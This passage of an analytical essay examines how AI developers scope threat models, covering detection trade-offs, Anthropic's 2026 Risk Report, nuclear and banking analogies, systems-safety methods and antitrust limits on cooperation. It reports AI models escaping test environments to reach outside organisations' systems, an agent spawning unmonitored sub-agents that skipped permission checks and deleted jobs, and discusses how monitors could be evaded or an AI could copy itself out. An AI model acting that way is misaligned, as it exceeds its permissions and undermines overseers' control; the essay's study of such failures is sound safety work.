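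This comparison uses an average for the broad set, which hides where the losses occur. The broad set contains all the original pathways plus others that account for 35% of the risk. Detecting even a little of that extra risk is a gain, provided the company doesn't become much worse at detecting the original pathways. The table shows how far its detection rate for those pathways could fall from 80% before the wider scope left it worse off.

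| Detection rate for the added dangers | Gain, as a share of total risk | Lowest acceptable rate for the original dangers |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5 points | 74% |
| 30% | 10.5 points | 63% |
| 50% | 17.5 points | 51% |

A short yearly review of outside conditions would hardly affect the original work, so it could be worthwhile even if it rarely found anything. Moving half the biosecurity team to study international politics would be much harder to justify.

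The 60% coverage assumed for the narrow set is the least certain figure in the example. With the narrow set, the company would detect 64% of the total risk if coverage were 80%, but only 32% if it were 40%, well below the broad set's 43%. The narrow set detects more as long as it covers more than about 53% of the risk, but nobody can measure that share directly, because that would require knowing the dangers the company left out.

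### False alarms

Each extra indicator also adds a chance of a false alarm. Suppose a company checks its indicators every quarter, and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the errors are independent, a company with 4 indicators gets at least one false alarm in 19% of quarters, and a company with 20 gets at least one in 64%.

The effect on staff depends on how rare real dangers are. Suppose there is a real danger in 2% of quarters, and the company detects it 48% of the time with 4 indicators or 43% of the time with 20. With 4 indicators, about one in 20 of the quarters with an alarm would contain a danger the company had really detected, compared with about one in 75 with 20 indicators. People who investigate dozens of false alarms in a row may stop taking alarms seriously.

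The company could make each indicator harder to trigger. To bring the overall false-alarm rate with 20 indicators back to 19%, it would have to cut each indicator's rate from 5% to about 1%, which usually means missing more real dangers. It could also respond only when at least two indicators go off in the same quarter. That would reduce the share of quarters with a false alarm from 64% to 26%, but the company would miss a danger that affects only one indicator.

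Anthropic's internal monitors use a second stage of automated filtering that reduces false alarms by a factor of about 185, so researchers need to read only around 50 cases a week. Mowshowitz notes that in two of the company's tests, the filtering also removed most of the true cases. He considers this tolerable if the losses are random, since repeated misbehaviour would still be detected, but worrying if they follow a pattern that an AI system could exploit.

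### Completeness as a premise in a safety argument

A company can show that every danger on its list is unlikely and still be wrong about the total risk. To conclude that the total is low, it also needs the premise that dangers missing from the list add little risk. Companies seldom state this premise, but Anthropic did in August 2026.

Anthropic's Risk Report divides the catastrophic harm expected from misaligned AI into harm through the eight pathways, harm through any other pathway, and harm from misalignment that someone creates on purpose. Anthropic defends its low estimate for the other pathways under the heading "Claim 7: Threat modeling is sufficient". It essentially argues that it thought carefully about how misalignment could lead to catastrophe and that the eight pathways cover the possibilities it could find. This argument takes up about two of the report's 186 pages, compared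 with about nine for the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities.

Mowshowitz considers the list useful and necessary but disagrees that ruling out these eight pathways rules out everything else. He draws a comparison with machine learning, where researchers judge a model on a "held out test set" of examples it did not see in training. Anthropic designed its safeguards with the eight pathways in mind, so their success against those pathways is weak evidence about a danger nobody expected.

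A simple example supports the criticism. Suppose that without safeguards, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.9% through the listed pathways and 0.1% through all others, so the list covers 90% of the risk. The company then builds safeguards that cut the risk from the listed pathways to 0.09% and leave the rest unchanged. The total falls from 1% to 0.19%, but the list now covers only 47% of it, and a safety argument that counted only the listed pathways would miss more than half of the remaining risk. The list becomes a less reliable guide to the remaining risk as the company reduces the dangers on it.

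Anthropic can reply that some of its safeguards also work against dangers it hasn't listed. A monitor for deception, for example, doesn't depend on what the deception is for. In the example, if general safeguards halved the risk from unlisted pathways, the list would cover 64% of the remaining risk. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the case for safety depend on how general the safeguards are. Anthropic would have to test that with dangers it hadn't used in designing them.

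Mowshowitz also objects that the threat model concentrates on intentional harm. It excludes sloppy code and honest mistakes, although an AI system could do great damage while pursuing a harmless goal. Anthropic could fill this gap in scope without considering anything outside the company.

People are poor at noticing what a list leaves out. In a 1978 experiment, the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein showed participants a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start. Some saw a version with major branches missing. They should have raised their estimate for "all other problems" about sixfold to account for the missing branches, but they only roughly doubled it. Experienced mechanics made a similar mistake. A company that finds its own list of risks convincing therefore has little evidence that the list is complete.

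Anthropic made some allowance for this kind of error by rating the overall misalignment risk "low", even though it thought its arguments probably still supported "very low". The Next Web reports that the decision was "genuinely contested inside the company". Outside reviewers can test the reasoning, but their access limits what else they can find. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes itself as relatively lightweight and based solely on the company's internal version of the report. Reviewers with only that access can point out a missing pathway if they think of one, but they can't search the company's records for signs of it.

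### Scope and monitoring failures in 2026

Three failures in 2026 show how poor monitoring and narrow scope can each hide a danger. The table gives a judgement on each case.

| Case | Did the company already track the danger? | Gap in scope | Gap in monitoring or reporting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's models break into Hugging Face | Yes, as a cyber risk | Small | Large |
| Anthropic's contractors use models without bioweapon filters | Yes, as a biological risk | Large, but inside the company's own operations | Large |
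| Anthropic understates how much AI speeds up its research | Yes, as automated research | Small by August | Large |

On 21 July, OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI already tracked this danger, so the main failure was the lack of monitoring. Mowshowitz also sees a lesson about scope, because he regards most of what happened at OpenAI as incidental harm, which fits poorly in a threat model built around deliberate sabotage. Adding accidents to the threat model might have helped, but adding wars or droughts would not have.

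The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests, where it found three incidents it had not previously noticed. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. An outside partner had built the test environments and mistakenly left them connected to the internet, although the models' instructions described a simulation with no internet access.

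Anthropic's later scan is a rare test of whether a broader search finds more incidents. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the initial review covered about 141,000 transcripts, or records of what the models did, and missed a set containing a fourth incident. Staff discovered that set while preparing files for METR. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many, and had Claude examine the 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access. The scan found the same four incidents and no others as severe.

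This result suggests that looking more widely doesn't always reveal more. The scan still gave useful evidence that there weren't many similar undiscovered incidents. But although it covered a lot of data, it looked for only one kind of failure, so it couldn't have found a model that quietly did poor safety research without using the internet.

Anthropic's diagnosis also suggests that a wider scope is not the remedy. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents to poor operational security and to two faults in the models: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. The company had described both faults in earlier publications but had not prevented the conditions in which they could hurt someone.

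The contractor case is the best evidence for a wider scope, though not for a geopolitical one. Anthropic had studied biological weapons closely but had overlooked one of the ways people could reach its models. Its February report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", The Next Web reports. About 50,000 people used those platforms to help train and evaluate the models. Outside vendors had vetted these people, but many lacked screening that could stop even the less sophisticated of the attackers Anthropic worries about.

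Poor monitoring made the gap last longer. The setting that turned off the filters also stopped the system from recording which exchanges the filters would have flagged. Anthropic had kept the transcripts, so it could search them later. Of the 1,197 it flagged as high risk, 757 came from its own teams and 378 from people deliberately testing the models. Staff read the remaining 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. The company still said the discovery made it more likely that similar problems existed elsewhere that it didn't know about. A complete inventory of who could use its models, and under which safeguards, would have been a better remedy than another threat model.

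In the third case, Anthropic measured the right thing but told the public too little about the result. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the public version of the August report described AI as speeding up the company's research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below 2 and added that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

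An earlier version of this threat model had a gap in scope. METR's review of the February report objected that Anthropic's argument overlooked how substantial acceleration could occur before AI fully automated research. The August report considered acceleration directly, which left problems with disclosure and with tests that could no longer measure further gains.

More data might not have settled the question either. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that METR's range for Anthropic's recent speed-up was roughly 1.3 to 3 times, well below and well above the threshold of 2. Even with unusual access to internal data, METR found that much of the evidence could plausibly be interpreted in several ways. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from the public version of METR's assessment that Anthropic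 had already crossed its threshold. A company that waits for certainty about a measure this imprecise is likely to raise the alarm late.

In a smaller incident at Anthropic, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on computers with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and none of them were under automated monitoring. Staff found out only when one of the agents deleted a large number of other jobs. The company believes this was a mistake but has no monitoring record to confirm it.

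These cases probably make monitoring seem more important, relative to scope, than it is. The companies discovered the failures in their own systems, mostly by searching records they already had. No similar search would reveal whether their products were slowly weakening a country's institutions. The cases show that a developer can miss a great deal even within a narrow scope, but they can't be used to estimate how much lies outside it.

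### Nuclear safety before Fukushima

Nuclear engineers estimate a plant's risk by listing events that could start an accident and tracing what would happen if safety systems then failed. Early studies concentrated on events inside the plant, such as a burst pipe. The 1975 American Reactor Safety Study treated earthquakes as a minor contributor to risk. Studies of individual American plants in the early 1980s found that earthquakes and fires could contribute much more.

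External hazards matter partly because they can disable several safeguards at once. Suppose a plant has two backup generators, each with a 1% chance of failing in an emergency. If the failures are independent, both will fail in one emergency in 10,000. But if one emergency in 100 is a flood that disables both generators, the chance of losing both is about 100 times as high. A study that leaves out floods will make the plant look far safer than it is.

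Before 2011, Japanese nuclear risk studies also dealt mainly with failures inside the plant. The Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO) had prepared its Fukushima Daiichi plant for a tsunami about 6 metres high. On 11 March 2011, a wave of roughly 14 metres flooded the emergency generators and electrical equipment, and three reactors melted down.

However, TEPCO's own staff had calculated in 2008 that a tsunami could reach 15.7 metres at the site if a large earthquake struck off Fukushima. The company asked for further study and had built no defences against such a wave by the time one came. A wider analysis had produced a warning, but no rule obliged the company to act on it. Inexpensive precautions would have helped even if people disagreed about the wave's height. One air-cooled generator survived the flood, and operators used it to keep two of the plant's other reactors under control.

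The comparison with nuclear power has limits. Engineers can use a wave's height to set requirements for doors and generators, and sand deposits record a great tsunami in 869. AI developers have no similar record of how wars or food crises affect AI misuse, and no simple way to turn a forecast into a design requirement. The nuclear experience best supports modelling outside events that could make several of a developer's safeguards fail at once, such as a power failure that stopped both automated monitoring and the staff who review alerts.

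### Bank supervision before 2008

Before the 2008 financial crisis, supervisors mainly checked whether each bank was sound on its own. That approach can miss a danger that arises when many banks respond to the same shock.

Suppose ten banks each have assets worth 100 and debts of 92, which leaves a cushion of 8 against losses. The value of their assets then falls by 5%, which cuts each bank's cushion to 3. Any one bank can make itself safer by selling some assets to repay debt, and its sales will barely affect prices. If all ten sell at once, prices might fall by another 4%. Each bank would then lose about 3.8 more, which exceeds its remaining cushion. All ten would be insolvent, even though each had passed its own check and acted sensibly.

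Northern Rock, a British mortgage lender, met its capital requirements in the summer of 2007. It depended on financial markets for most of its funding, and when those markets froze in August, it couldn't replace the money. By September, its customers were queuing to withdraw their savings. A supervisor who looked only at the quality of the bank's loans would have missed the main threat, which came from other institutions' reluctance to lend.

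Narrow scope was again only part of the problem. The British regulator's own review in 2008 found that it had supervised Northern Rock poorly even under its existing approach. The Bank of England had been publishing reports on weaknesses in the wider financial system for years and had warned that investors were taking too little account of risk. But it had few powers to make banks change course, and its reports did not prevent the crisis.

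The combined risk from banks is also easier to measure than the combined risk from AI developers. Banks record what they owe one another in money, and regulators can demand those figures, but no common measure exists for how one company's AI models add to the effects of another's. Central banks could also lend to struggling banks during the crisis, while nobody has an equivalent way to stop harm from AI spreading. The comparison supports assessing an industry as a whole, but it supports including wars or the climate less strongly. After the crisis, governments mostly gave the task of monitoring the whole financial system to public bodies, such as the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, and did not expect each bank to model that system alone.

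### How companies search for unknown risks

Anthropic made several of its recent discoveries through luck or other people, which helps explain why Stelling and colleagues gave every company a low score for seeking out unknown kinds of risk. It learned of the cybersecurity incidents through a competitor's disclosure, of contractors' unauthorised access to its models through an outside tip, and of the unmonitored agents through damage to other people's work.

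Anthropic has some deliberate methods for finding risks. It let a METR staff member spend three weeks looking for ways to defeat its internal monitoring. The tester found several new weaknesses, though none as severe as those the company already knew about. Anthropic also interviewed people in fields such as robotics and biotechnology to learn whether AI was speeding up their work in ways that could be dangerous. Such interviews require few resources and look beyond the company, but the evidence can be limited. For example, the estimate that AI had accelerated robotics research by 10% came from one person.

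Anthropic asked an instance of Claude to review a draft of the August report against internal messages, documents and code. Claude took 24 minutes and found a section that was more reassuring than the full record supported. Anthropic published the criticism and called it fair. An AI reviewer can read far more than a person in that time, but this one was assessing the risk from models like itself, so it can't replace an independent human review. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review of the report but had not done so.

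Mowshowitz suggests two changes to the company's monitoring. The first is to flag anything the monitors can't explain, because an odd event may be the first sign of an unfamiliar problem. The second is to check a small random sample of every kind of activity, including activity that seems harmless, so that an AI system could never be sure it was unobserved. Both changes would produce more false alarms, but random checks would take fewer resources because the company can choose how many to make.

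Some dangers can be detected only by looking across many requests. Anthropic plans to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, partly because an attacker can divide a harmful project into steps that each look innocent. The company has already caught some attacks only by comparing requests over time. The plan disadvantages customers who had arranged for the company to keep none of their data.

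A developer could also estimate how many pathways its list is missing by borrowing a method biologists use to count animals. Two teams would list pathways independently, and the developer would compare the results. If one team found 12 pathways, the other found 10, and 8 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 12 × 10 ÷ 8, or 15. The teams would have found 14 different pathways between them, so about one would be missing. If only 3 were on both lists, the estimated total would be 40, and about 21 would be missing.

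The estimate is too optimistic if both teams have read the same papers and overlook the same pathways, because their lists will then overlap even if both are incomplete. It also gives every pathway equal weight, although a single missing one could matter more than all the rest. A company would get a better estimate by choosing one team from outside the AI industry and not showing it the existing list.

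## Methods and divisions of labour for a wider scope

Two independent teams can estimate how many pathways their lists are missing, but they are unlikely to find a pathway that their methods can't represent. A company that wants a wider scope therefore has to choose methods as well as topics. It also has to decide how much of the extra work to do itself and how much to leave to industry bodies and governments.

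### Fault trees and step-by-step models

To draw a fault tree, an engineer starts with the outcome to be prevented and works backwards through the failures that could cause it. Suppose a harmful change to a company's software goes live only if an automated test, a human reviewer and a monitoring system all miss it. If each misses 10% of harmful changes and their errors are independent, 1 harmful change in 1,000 gets through. If a miss by any one of them were enough, about 27% would.

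Step-by-step probability models work forwards, multiplying the chances of successive stages, as in the earlier chain from a drought to a pandemic. Both methods suit pathways with a clear beginning, a known order of events and some data about each step. Cyberattacks are a good example because MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, gives analysts a standard way to divide an attack into steps, and decades of threat intelligence help them estimate the numbers.

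Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) argue in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that this approach breaks down when the danger is loss of control over AI. Nobody has agreed on the steps, no catastrophic case has occurred from which to estimate frequencies, and tests of whether a model is inclined to misbehave are too immature to supply the missing figures. Fault trees also trace harm to parts that failed, so an analyst can overlook parts that work as intended but interact badly. And they assume an identifiable triggering event, which a gradual loss of control may not have.

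### Control loops and drift

Carlucci and colleagues used three methods from systems safety, a branch of engineering for finding hazards in how people, machines and rules interact.

| Method | What the analyst examines | A problem it can reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Systems-Theoretic Early Concept Analysis (STECA) | An organisation's plans for running a system | A duty that the plans assign to nobody |
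| Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) | Who controls what, and what feedback they receive | A shutdown order that comes too late |
| Functional Resonance Analysis Method (FRAM) | How ordinary variation in connected tasks adds up | Safeguards that weaken together although none has failed |

In STPA, the analyst first lists the losses to avoid and the hazardous states that could lead to them, then draws the system as a set of controllers that give instructions and receive feedback. Next, the analyst considers how each instruction could cause harm by being missing, given when it shouldn't be, badly timed, or stopped at the wrong moment.

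Suppose an AI agent makes one change a minute, an alarm reaches the safety team after 30 minutes, and managers take another 20 to approve a shutdown. The agent will have made 50 changes by then, even though the alarm, the managers and the off switch all worked. An engineer might count each of them as a success in a fault tree.

FRAM deals with slower changes. In the earlier example, three checks each miss 10% of harmful changes, so 1 in 1,000 gets through. Over a year, the company might add exceptions to the test, give the reviewer more code to read, and remove monitoring rules that seldom find anything. If each check then misses 30%, 27 in 1,000 get through. An engineer could put the new figures into the fault tree, but using the tree wouldn't prompt them to look for those figures. An analyst using FRAM looks for pressures that act on all three checks, such as a growing workload.

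### A study of a generic AI company

Carlucci and colleagues applied the methods to an imaginary frontier developer whose staff use an AI agent to write code. They based its safeguards on company documents, laws and research on controlling AI, and filled some gaps with assumptions. The company is fairly careful. It logs and monitors the agent's work, restricts access to its models' weights, isolates at least some agents, and normally requires a person to review code before it enters the shared codebase. They wanted to know whether people could still lose the ability to constrain, audit, reverse or halt the agent's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

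The STECA analysis produced about 50 separate points on which the published plans needed checking for completeness or consistency. The plans describe monitoring and access controls in some detail but are much vaguer about who makes and revises the rules. Carlucci and colleagues found three main patterns:

- The plans name nobody to carry out four tasks: maintaining access policy, assessing catastrophic risk and summarising it each quarter, pausing or restricting a model, and reporting incidents.
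- They describe four safeguards, including sandboxes and lists of permitted commands, without saying who writes the rules that each one enforces.
- They name someone who can expand a model's use inside the company before a full audit, but nobody with the matching power to reduce it.

These findings cover public documents, and the researchers acknowledge that a company may have assigned all of these tasks privately. The missing names still matter to outsiders, particularly for the risk assessments and quarterly summaries, which California law requires.

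The FRAM analysis produced four patterns. The first is the joint weakening of safeguards described above. The second occurs overnight, when the company gives staff a new model but keeps monitors calibrated for the old one. The third builds up as the agent's code, tests and documentation become the standard for judging its later work, so that any bias in the agent gradually comes to look normal. The fourth arises because reviewers read the agent's explanation before or alongside its code, and tend to check whether the code matches the explanation instead of judging the code independently. Reviewers could make this mistake even with plenty of time.

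Carlucci and colleagues dropped two further patterns, one because the assumed safeguards made it unrealistic and the other because it amounted to ordinary software maintenance. Dropping them is a good sign, since an analyst learns little by keeping every imaginable hazard. But they had no operational data and so give no probabilities or ranking, which means a company would still have to decide which hazards to address first.

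The study is also limited because the researchers had only descriptions of how people are supposed to work, whereas Erik Hollnagel developed FRAM to study how they actually work. FRAM assumes that everyone is doing their best under imperfect conditions, so it fits poorly if an AI agent is deliberately evading its monitors. AI models proposed some of the candidate scenarios, which may have skewed the selection.

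Different analysts would also plausibly draw different control structures from the same documents and find different hazards. Carlucci and colleagues consider this normal for such methods, which make an analyst's judgements easier to check but still rely on them. They didn't measure how much analysts would differ. If two competent teams produced very different lists, neither list would be good evidence that a company had found most of its hazards.

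The study therefore shows that the methods can identify plausible hazards that tests of a model would miss, but it doesn't show that these hazards exist at any real company. Anthropic's missing bioweapon filters, which came to light two months later, offer some support for the first FRAM pattern, in which exceptions to safeguards accumulate. But one case can't show how common such failures are.

Carlucci and colleagues drew the system boundary around the company. They recognised that society could suffer far greater losses than the developer. If a model were stolen, for example, the company would lose property, while everyone else could face the model's uncontrolled spread. They kept societal losses separate from the company's because combining them would make the analysis "too diffuse to generate actionable requirements".

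This is a practical reason for limiting the analysis to the company, and it doesn't imply that wider dangers are smaller. The methods can extend further, since engineers in other fields have drawn control structures that include regulators and legislatures. But the methods are less useful where nobody is in control. An analyst can ask whether a safety team's shutdown order would arrive in time, but no one can give an equivalent order to end a war or restore trust in a government.

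### Pathway modelling by dimensions

*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* uses a simpler method and covers a much wider scope. The analyst describes each risk along seven dimensions, then draws a flowchart from the source of danger to the harm. The table shows how the paper classifies two of its six risks.

| Dimension | What it describes | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risk | Geopolitical risk |
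|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Whether someone means to cause harm | Intentional | Unintentional |
| Competency | Whether the AI does harm by succeeding or by failing | Competent | Variable |
| Entity | Whether people, AI or both cause the harm | Humans | Variable |
| Polarity | Whether one agent causes it or several interact | Single agent | Variable |
| Linearity | Whether causes form a simple chain or feed back on one another | Linear | Non-linear |
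| Reach | Whether the harm spreads beyond those involved | Internalised | Externalised |
| Order | Whether the harm is direct or follows from an earlier effect | First-order | Second-order |

In the geopolitical pathway, countries race to develop AI ahead of their rivals. The race raises tension between them until a trigger sets off a crisis, which becomes a war. Almost anything could be the trigger, because a minor event can escalate quickly once relations are bad enough. The paper compares this to the Cold War, when superpower rivalry made local wars, such as those in Vietnam and Afghanistan, larger and more intense. Its remedies are mostly diplomatic and have little to do with how companies build or release AI.

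A developer could do little with this flowchart by itself. It has no probabilities, doesn't specify the trigger, and doesn't connect the war to any safeguard. It would therefore fail the second part of the test for drivers, which requires that the analysis could change a decision. To make it useful, the developer would have to add a branch, such as one from rising tension to more attempts by foreign intelligence services to steal its models.

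The dimensions are more useful for choosing a method or a remedy. The paper recommends checking who customers are to address intentional harm, and using methods such as STPA for non-linear risks. However, some of the classifications are doubtful. The paper treats a biological attack as "internalised", meaning the harm falls mainly on those involved, although most victims of a pandemic would have no connection to the attacker or the AI company. It also lists the competency of gradual loss of control as "variable" in one place and "competent" in another. The paper acknowledges that its dimensions are subjective.

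The paper concludes that developers cannot control many of the six risks it covers, and that managing the risks requires work on models, on the products that use them, and in politics and society. This raises the question of who should do each part.

### Who should model what

One answer is to divide the work into layers.

| Layer | What it would model | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
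| Developers | Their own models, staff, customers and safeguards | They can test these and change them | They profit from reassuring results |
| Industry bodies | Attacks that move between companies and the combined effects of several models | They can compare evidence from many companies | Members can withhold evidence |
| Governments | Wars, food crises, public health and relations between states | They have a public mandate and access to intelligence | They may act slowly and know little about AI |

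This arrangement avoids duplication. Suppose ten developers each spend 100 working days forecasting conflict between major powers, or 1,000 days in all. A public body could instead spend 300 days on one forecast, and each developer could spend 20 days working out the consequences for its own safeguards, for a total of 500. But if the shared forecast is wrong, all ten developers will prepare for the wrong future, whereas ten separate forecasts probably wouldn't all contain the same mistake.

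The opposing view is that developers must model all three layers themselves. Its supporters can argue that a company shouldn't release a dangerous product on the assumption that someone else has studied the consequences. A government might not do its share of the modelling. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, reports that President Trump rejected AI companies' calls for regulation and described efforts to limit the technology as part of a "conspiracy". A developer that relied on such a government to model AI-related dangers might go a long time without the results.

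But a developer can't acquire a public mandate or a foreign intelligence service by doing more work, so its account of the outer layers would often be poor. The disagreement matters less once one separates forecasting an event from working out how it would affect a company's safeguards. A government can forecast a war, but only the developer can work out whether its own safeguards would still work during one, and it doesn't need a forecast to do so.

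Even the boundaries between organisations' roles are hard to draw. AI management standards call for each organisation to identify its role, such as producer, provider or customer. Ziosi and colleagues point out that frontier AI blurs these roles, because companies such as Microsoft and Google have several and customers retrain models for new purposes. There is no standard way to list what a company's system depends on or who is responsible where two systems meet, so problems there can be missed. Ziosi and colleagues assign this work jointly to regulators, developers, supply-chain experts and standards bodies.

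### Planning for failed safeguards

Most threat models help a company prevent harm, but several organisations may have to respond if prevention fails. *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* (Mengesha, 2026) argues that companies' policies implicitly assume prevention will succeed. The policies set internal triggers for each type of hazard but have no agreed response to events that cross categories. Examples include a cyberattack that disables a research laboratory's biosafety systems, and a model that copies itself out of a company but fails to improve itself, so that nobody knows how dangerous it is.

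Companies have little incentive to fill this gap. Suppose a joint emergency exercise would cost its organiser 10 and be worth 4 to each of five companies. The total benefit would be 20, but any company that paid for the exercise alone would lose 6. Companies may also prefer to keep their plans vague, because a published plan limits what they can do under competitive pressure. Uncertainty about the danger also makes cooperation harder. Mengesha cites experiments on climate change in which cooperation collapsed when people didn't know where the catastrophic threshold lay.

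Mengesha proposes a Scenario Response Registry. A public authority would run it, and an independent panel would choose the scenarios. AI developers, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies would each file a plan stating what would make them act, what they would do, and what resources they had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and look for gaps. Organisations with good plans might get easier access to public computing power, and those that failed to act as promised might forfeit a bond.

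Suppose criminals steal a model and run it on rented computers. The developer's plan might rely on the cloud provider to switch the computers off within an hour, while the cloud provider's plan is to wait for a court order. Each plan looks reasonable alone. The authority would find the conflict by reading the two plans together, without estimating how likely the theft is.

Mengesha warns that the registry's scenarios could be too narrow to include dangers that cross categories or too broad to prepare for properly. Organisations might also file plans they can't carry out, or mistake a filed plan for real readiness. Nobody has tried the idea with frontier AI. Its closest precedents, in nuclear safety and public health, took decades to develop, and countries still lag behind their commitments under the International Health Regulations. But a trial would require only a set of scenarios, willing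 participants, a reviewing body and regular exercises.

Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026), published on 8 December, also divides responsibility among many organisations. It argues that computing providers, model developers, application developers and the organisations that use AI can each see different risks and control different safeguards. Giella (2026), in *Microsoft warns AI companies can’t be trusted to police themselves*, quotes Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, as saying that the technology sector has created "a system that no one within it controls".

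Microsoft wants governments to test the most advanced models before release and to set limits on autonomous AI research. It also wants providers of large-scale computing power, or of special access to dangerous capabilities, to check who their customers are. Microsoft expects dangerous capabilities to spread, so its proposals for society call for governments and companies to use the time between a breakthrough and its wider availability to strengthen the systems that attackers could target. They would fix software flaws faster, protect critical infrastructure, and improve screening of customers and genetic sequences to make biological attacks harder.

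Microsoft separates three incident-related tasks that are often confused: mandatory reporting of critical incidents, joint work to contain them, and protected sharing of near misses and warning signs. Separating them would help threat modelling, because a company that fears punishment for near misses has a reason not to look for them.

The proposals are broad, but they trace AI's effects on the world. Their executive summary doesn't discuss how a famine or war unrelated to AI might make an AI-assisted attack more likely or more deadly. Many of the measures would still help, since a well-protected power grid is useful whatever the attacker's motive. Microsoft's own Frontier Governance Framework from February 2026, which is separate from OpenAI's document of the same name, tracks a list of high-risk capabilities. The company therefore keeps a fairly narrow scope for itself and asks governments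 to take on much of the rest, which is consistent with a layered arrangement. It also sells computing power and AI products, so it has an interest in who pays for each layer.

### Secrecy

Dividing the work is useful only if the layers can exchange results, but much of the relevant information is secret. Carlucci and colleagues want developers to report how much of their agents' activity they monitor, how long they take to respond to an alert, and how many exceptions to their access rules have built up. Because an attacker would also want this information, they suggest publishing only totals or redacted figures and giving the full data to a designated auditor, such as a national AI safety institute.

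Secrecy also limits what governments can tell AI companies. A government may have good evidence that a foreign intelligence service plans to steal AI models but be unable to share it with a company whose staff lack security clearance. It could issue a more general warning, for example that developers should expect more attacks by well-funded groups over the next year. The company could then strengthen its security, though it would have to trust a judgement it couldn't check.

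Rival states are even less willing to share. Mengesha thinks a global system with uniform standards and binding enforcement is unrealistic under current conditions, and recommends starting with national registries or agreements between friendly countries. If these used compatible procedures, governments could connect them later. This approach would leave out some of the states whose behaviour matters most to a model of an international AI race.

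### Antitrust law

Competition law is a particular difficulty for the industry layer because it restricts even well-intentioned agreements among rivals. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging AI companies to cooperate on slowing development. The leaders of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly supported his proposals the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued the companies in federal court in California.

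The plaintiffs in a Sherman Act lawsuit allege that AI companies illegally agreed to slow down, which would make subscriptions less valuable. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that they built the complaint from the companies' own public statements. According to Huamani, the plaintiffs object to a private agreement among competitors, not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking the government for regulation or an exemption.

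Amodei had anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, replied that companies didn't need to wait for one. That month, OpenAI's policy chief said the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026).

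The request for a waiver met strong opposition. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to an exemption for such powerful companies. The chair of the Federal Trade Commission, Andrew Ferguson, doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more safety regulation and protection from antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October the Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep competitors out, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request a ruse and proposed another way to structure safety talks.

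Threat modelling may not require a broad antitrust waiver. Miller, an antitrust lawyer, argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes leave companies more room for joint safety work than the debate suggests. Regulators could also issue clearer guidance, an option that contributors to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) weighed against relying on existing law alone. In *AI Safety Regulation Pushed by OpenAI and Anthropic*, Mills (2026) describes a narrower option before Congress, a bill backed by Senators Banks and Schiff that would exempt only the sharing of information about threats.

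The legal risk probably depends on what companies share. If one developer tells another how attackers got past its filters, both can improve their safeguards without agreeing on prices or release dates. A joint model of the AI race would be much more sensitive, because the companies would need to exchange launch plans, expected capabilities and spending on safety. Competition may therefore be the hardest driver for developers to model together. They could instead send the figures separately to a public body, which would publish only a combined assessment. Each company would learn how dangerous the race had become without seeing any rival's plans.

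### Drivers that fall between layers

Even willing organisations can leave a threat unaddressed if each assumes that another has dealt with it. Suppose a developer runs its most capable model in a rented data centre in a foreign country at growing risk of war. The developer's threat model for theft covers hackers and disloyal staff, the cloud provider has planned for power cuts, and the host government has planned for an invasion. None of the three has considered that an enemy army could seize the building and the model inside it.

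Carlucci and colleagues found a similar gap in company documents, where important tasks had no named owner. A registry or industry body could run the same check across organisations, recording for each driver who estimates how likely the event is, who works out its effect on the safeguards, and who has the power to act. In the data centre example, the government could estimate the likelihood, the cloud provider could say how quickly it can erase the model, and the developer could decide when to order the erasure.

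Some drivers will still have no owner, because accepting responsibility takes money and invites blame. The developer has the strongest reason to step in when such a driver threatens its own model, since it can still choose to run the model somewhere else. It can do much less about a slow loss of trust in public institutions, which no single organisation can measure or reverse.
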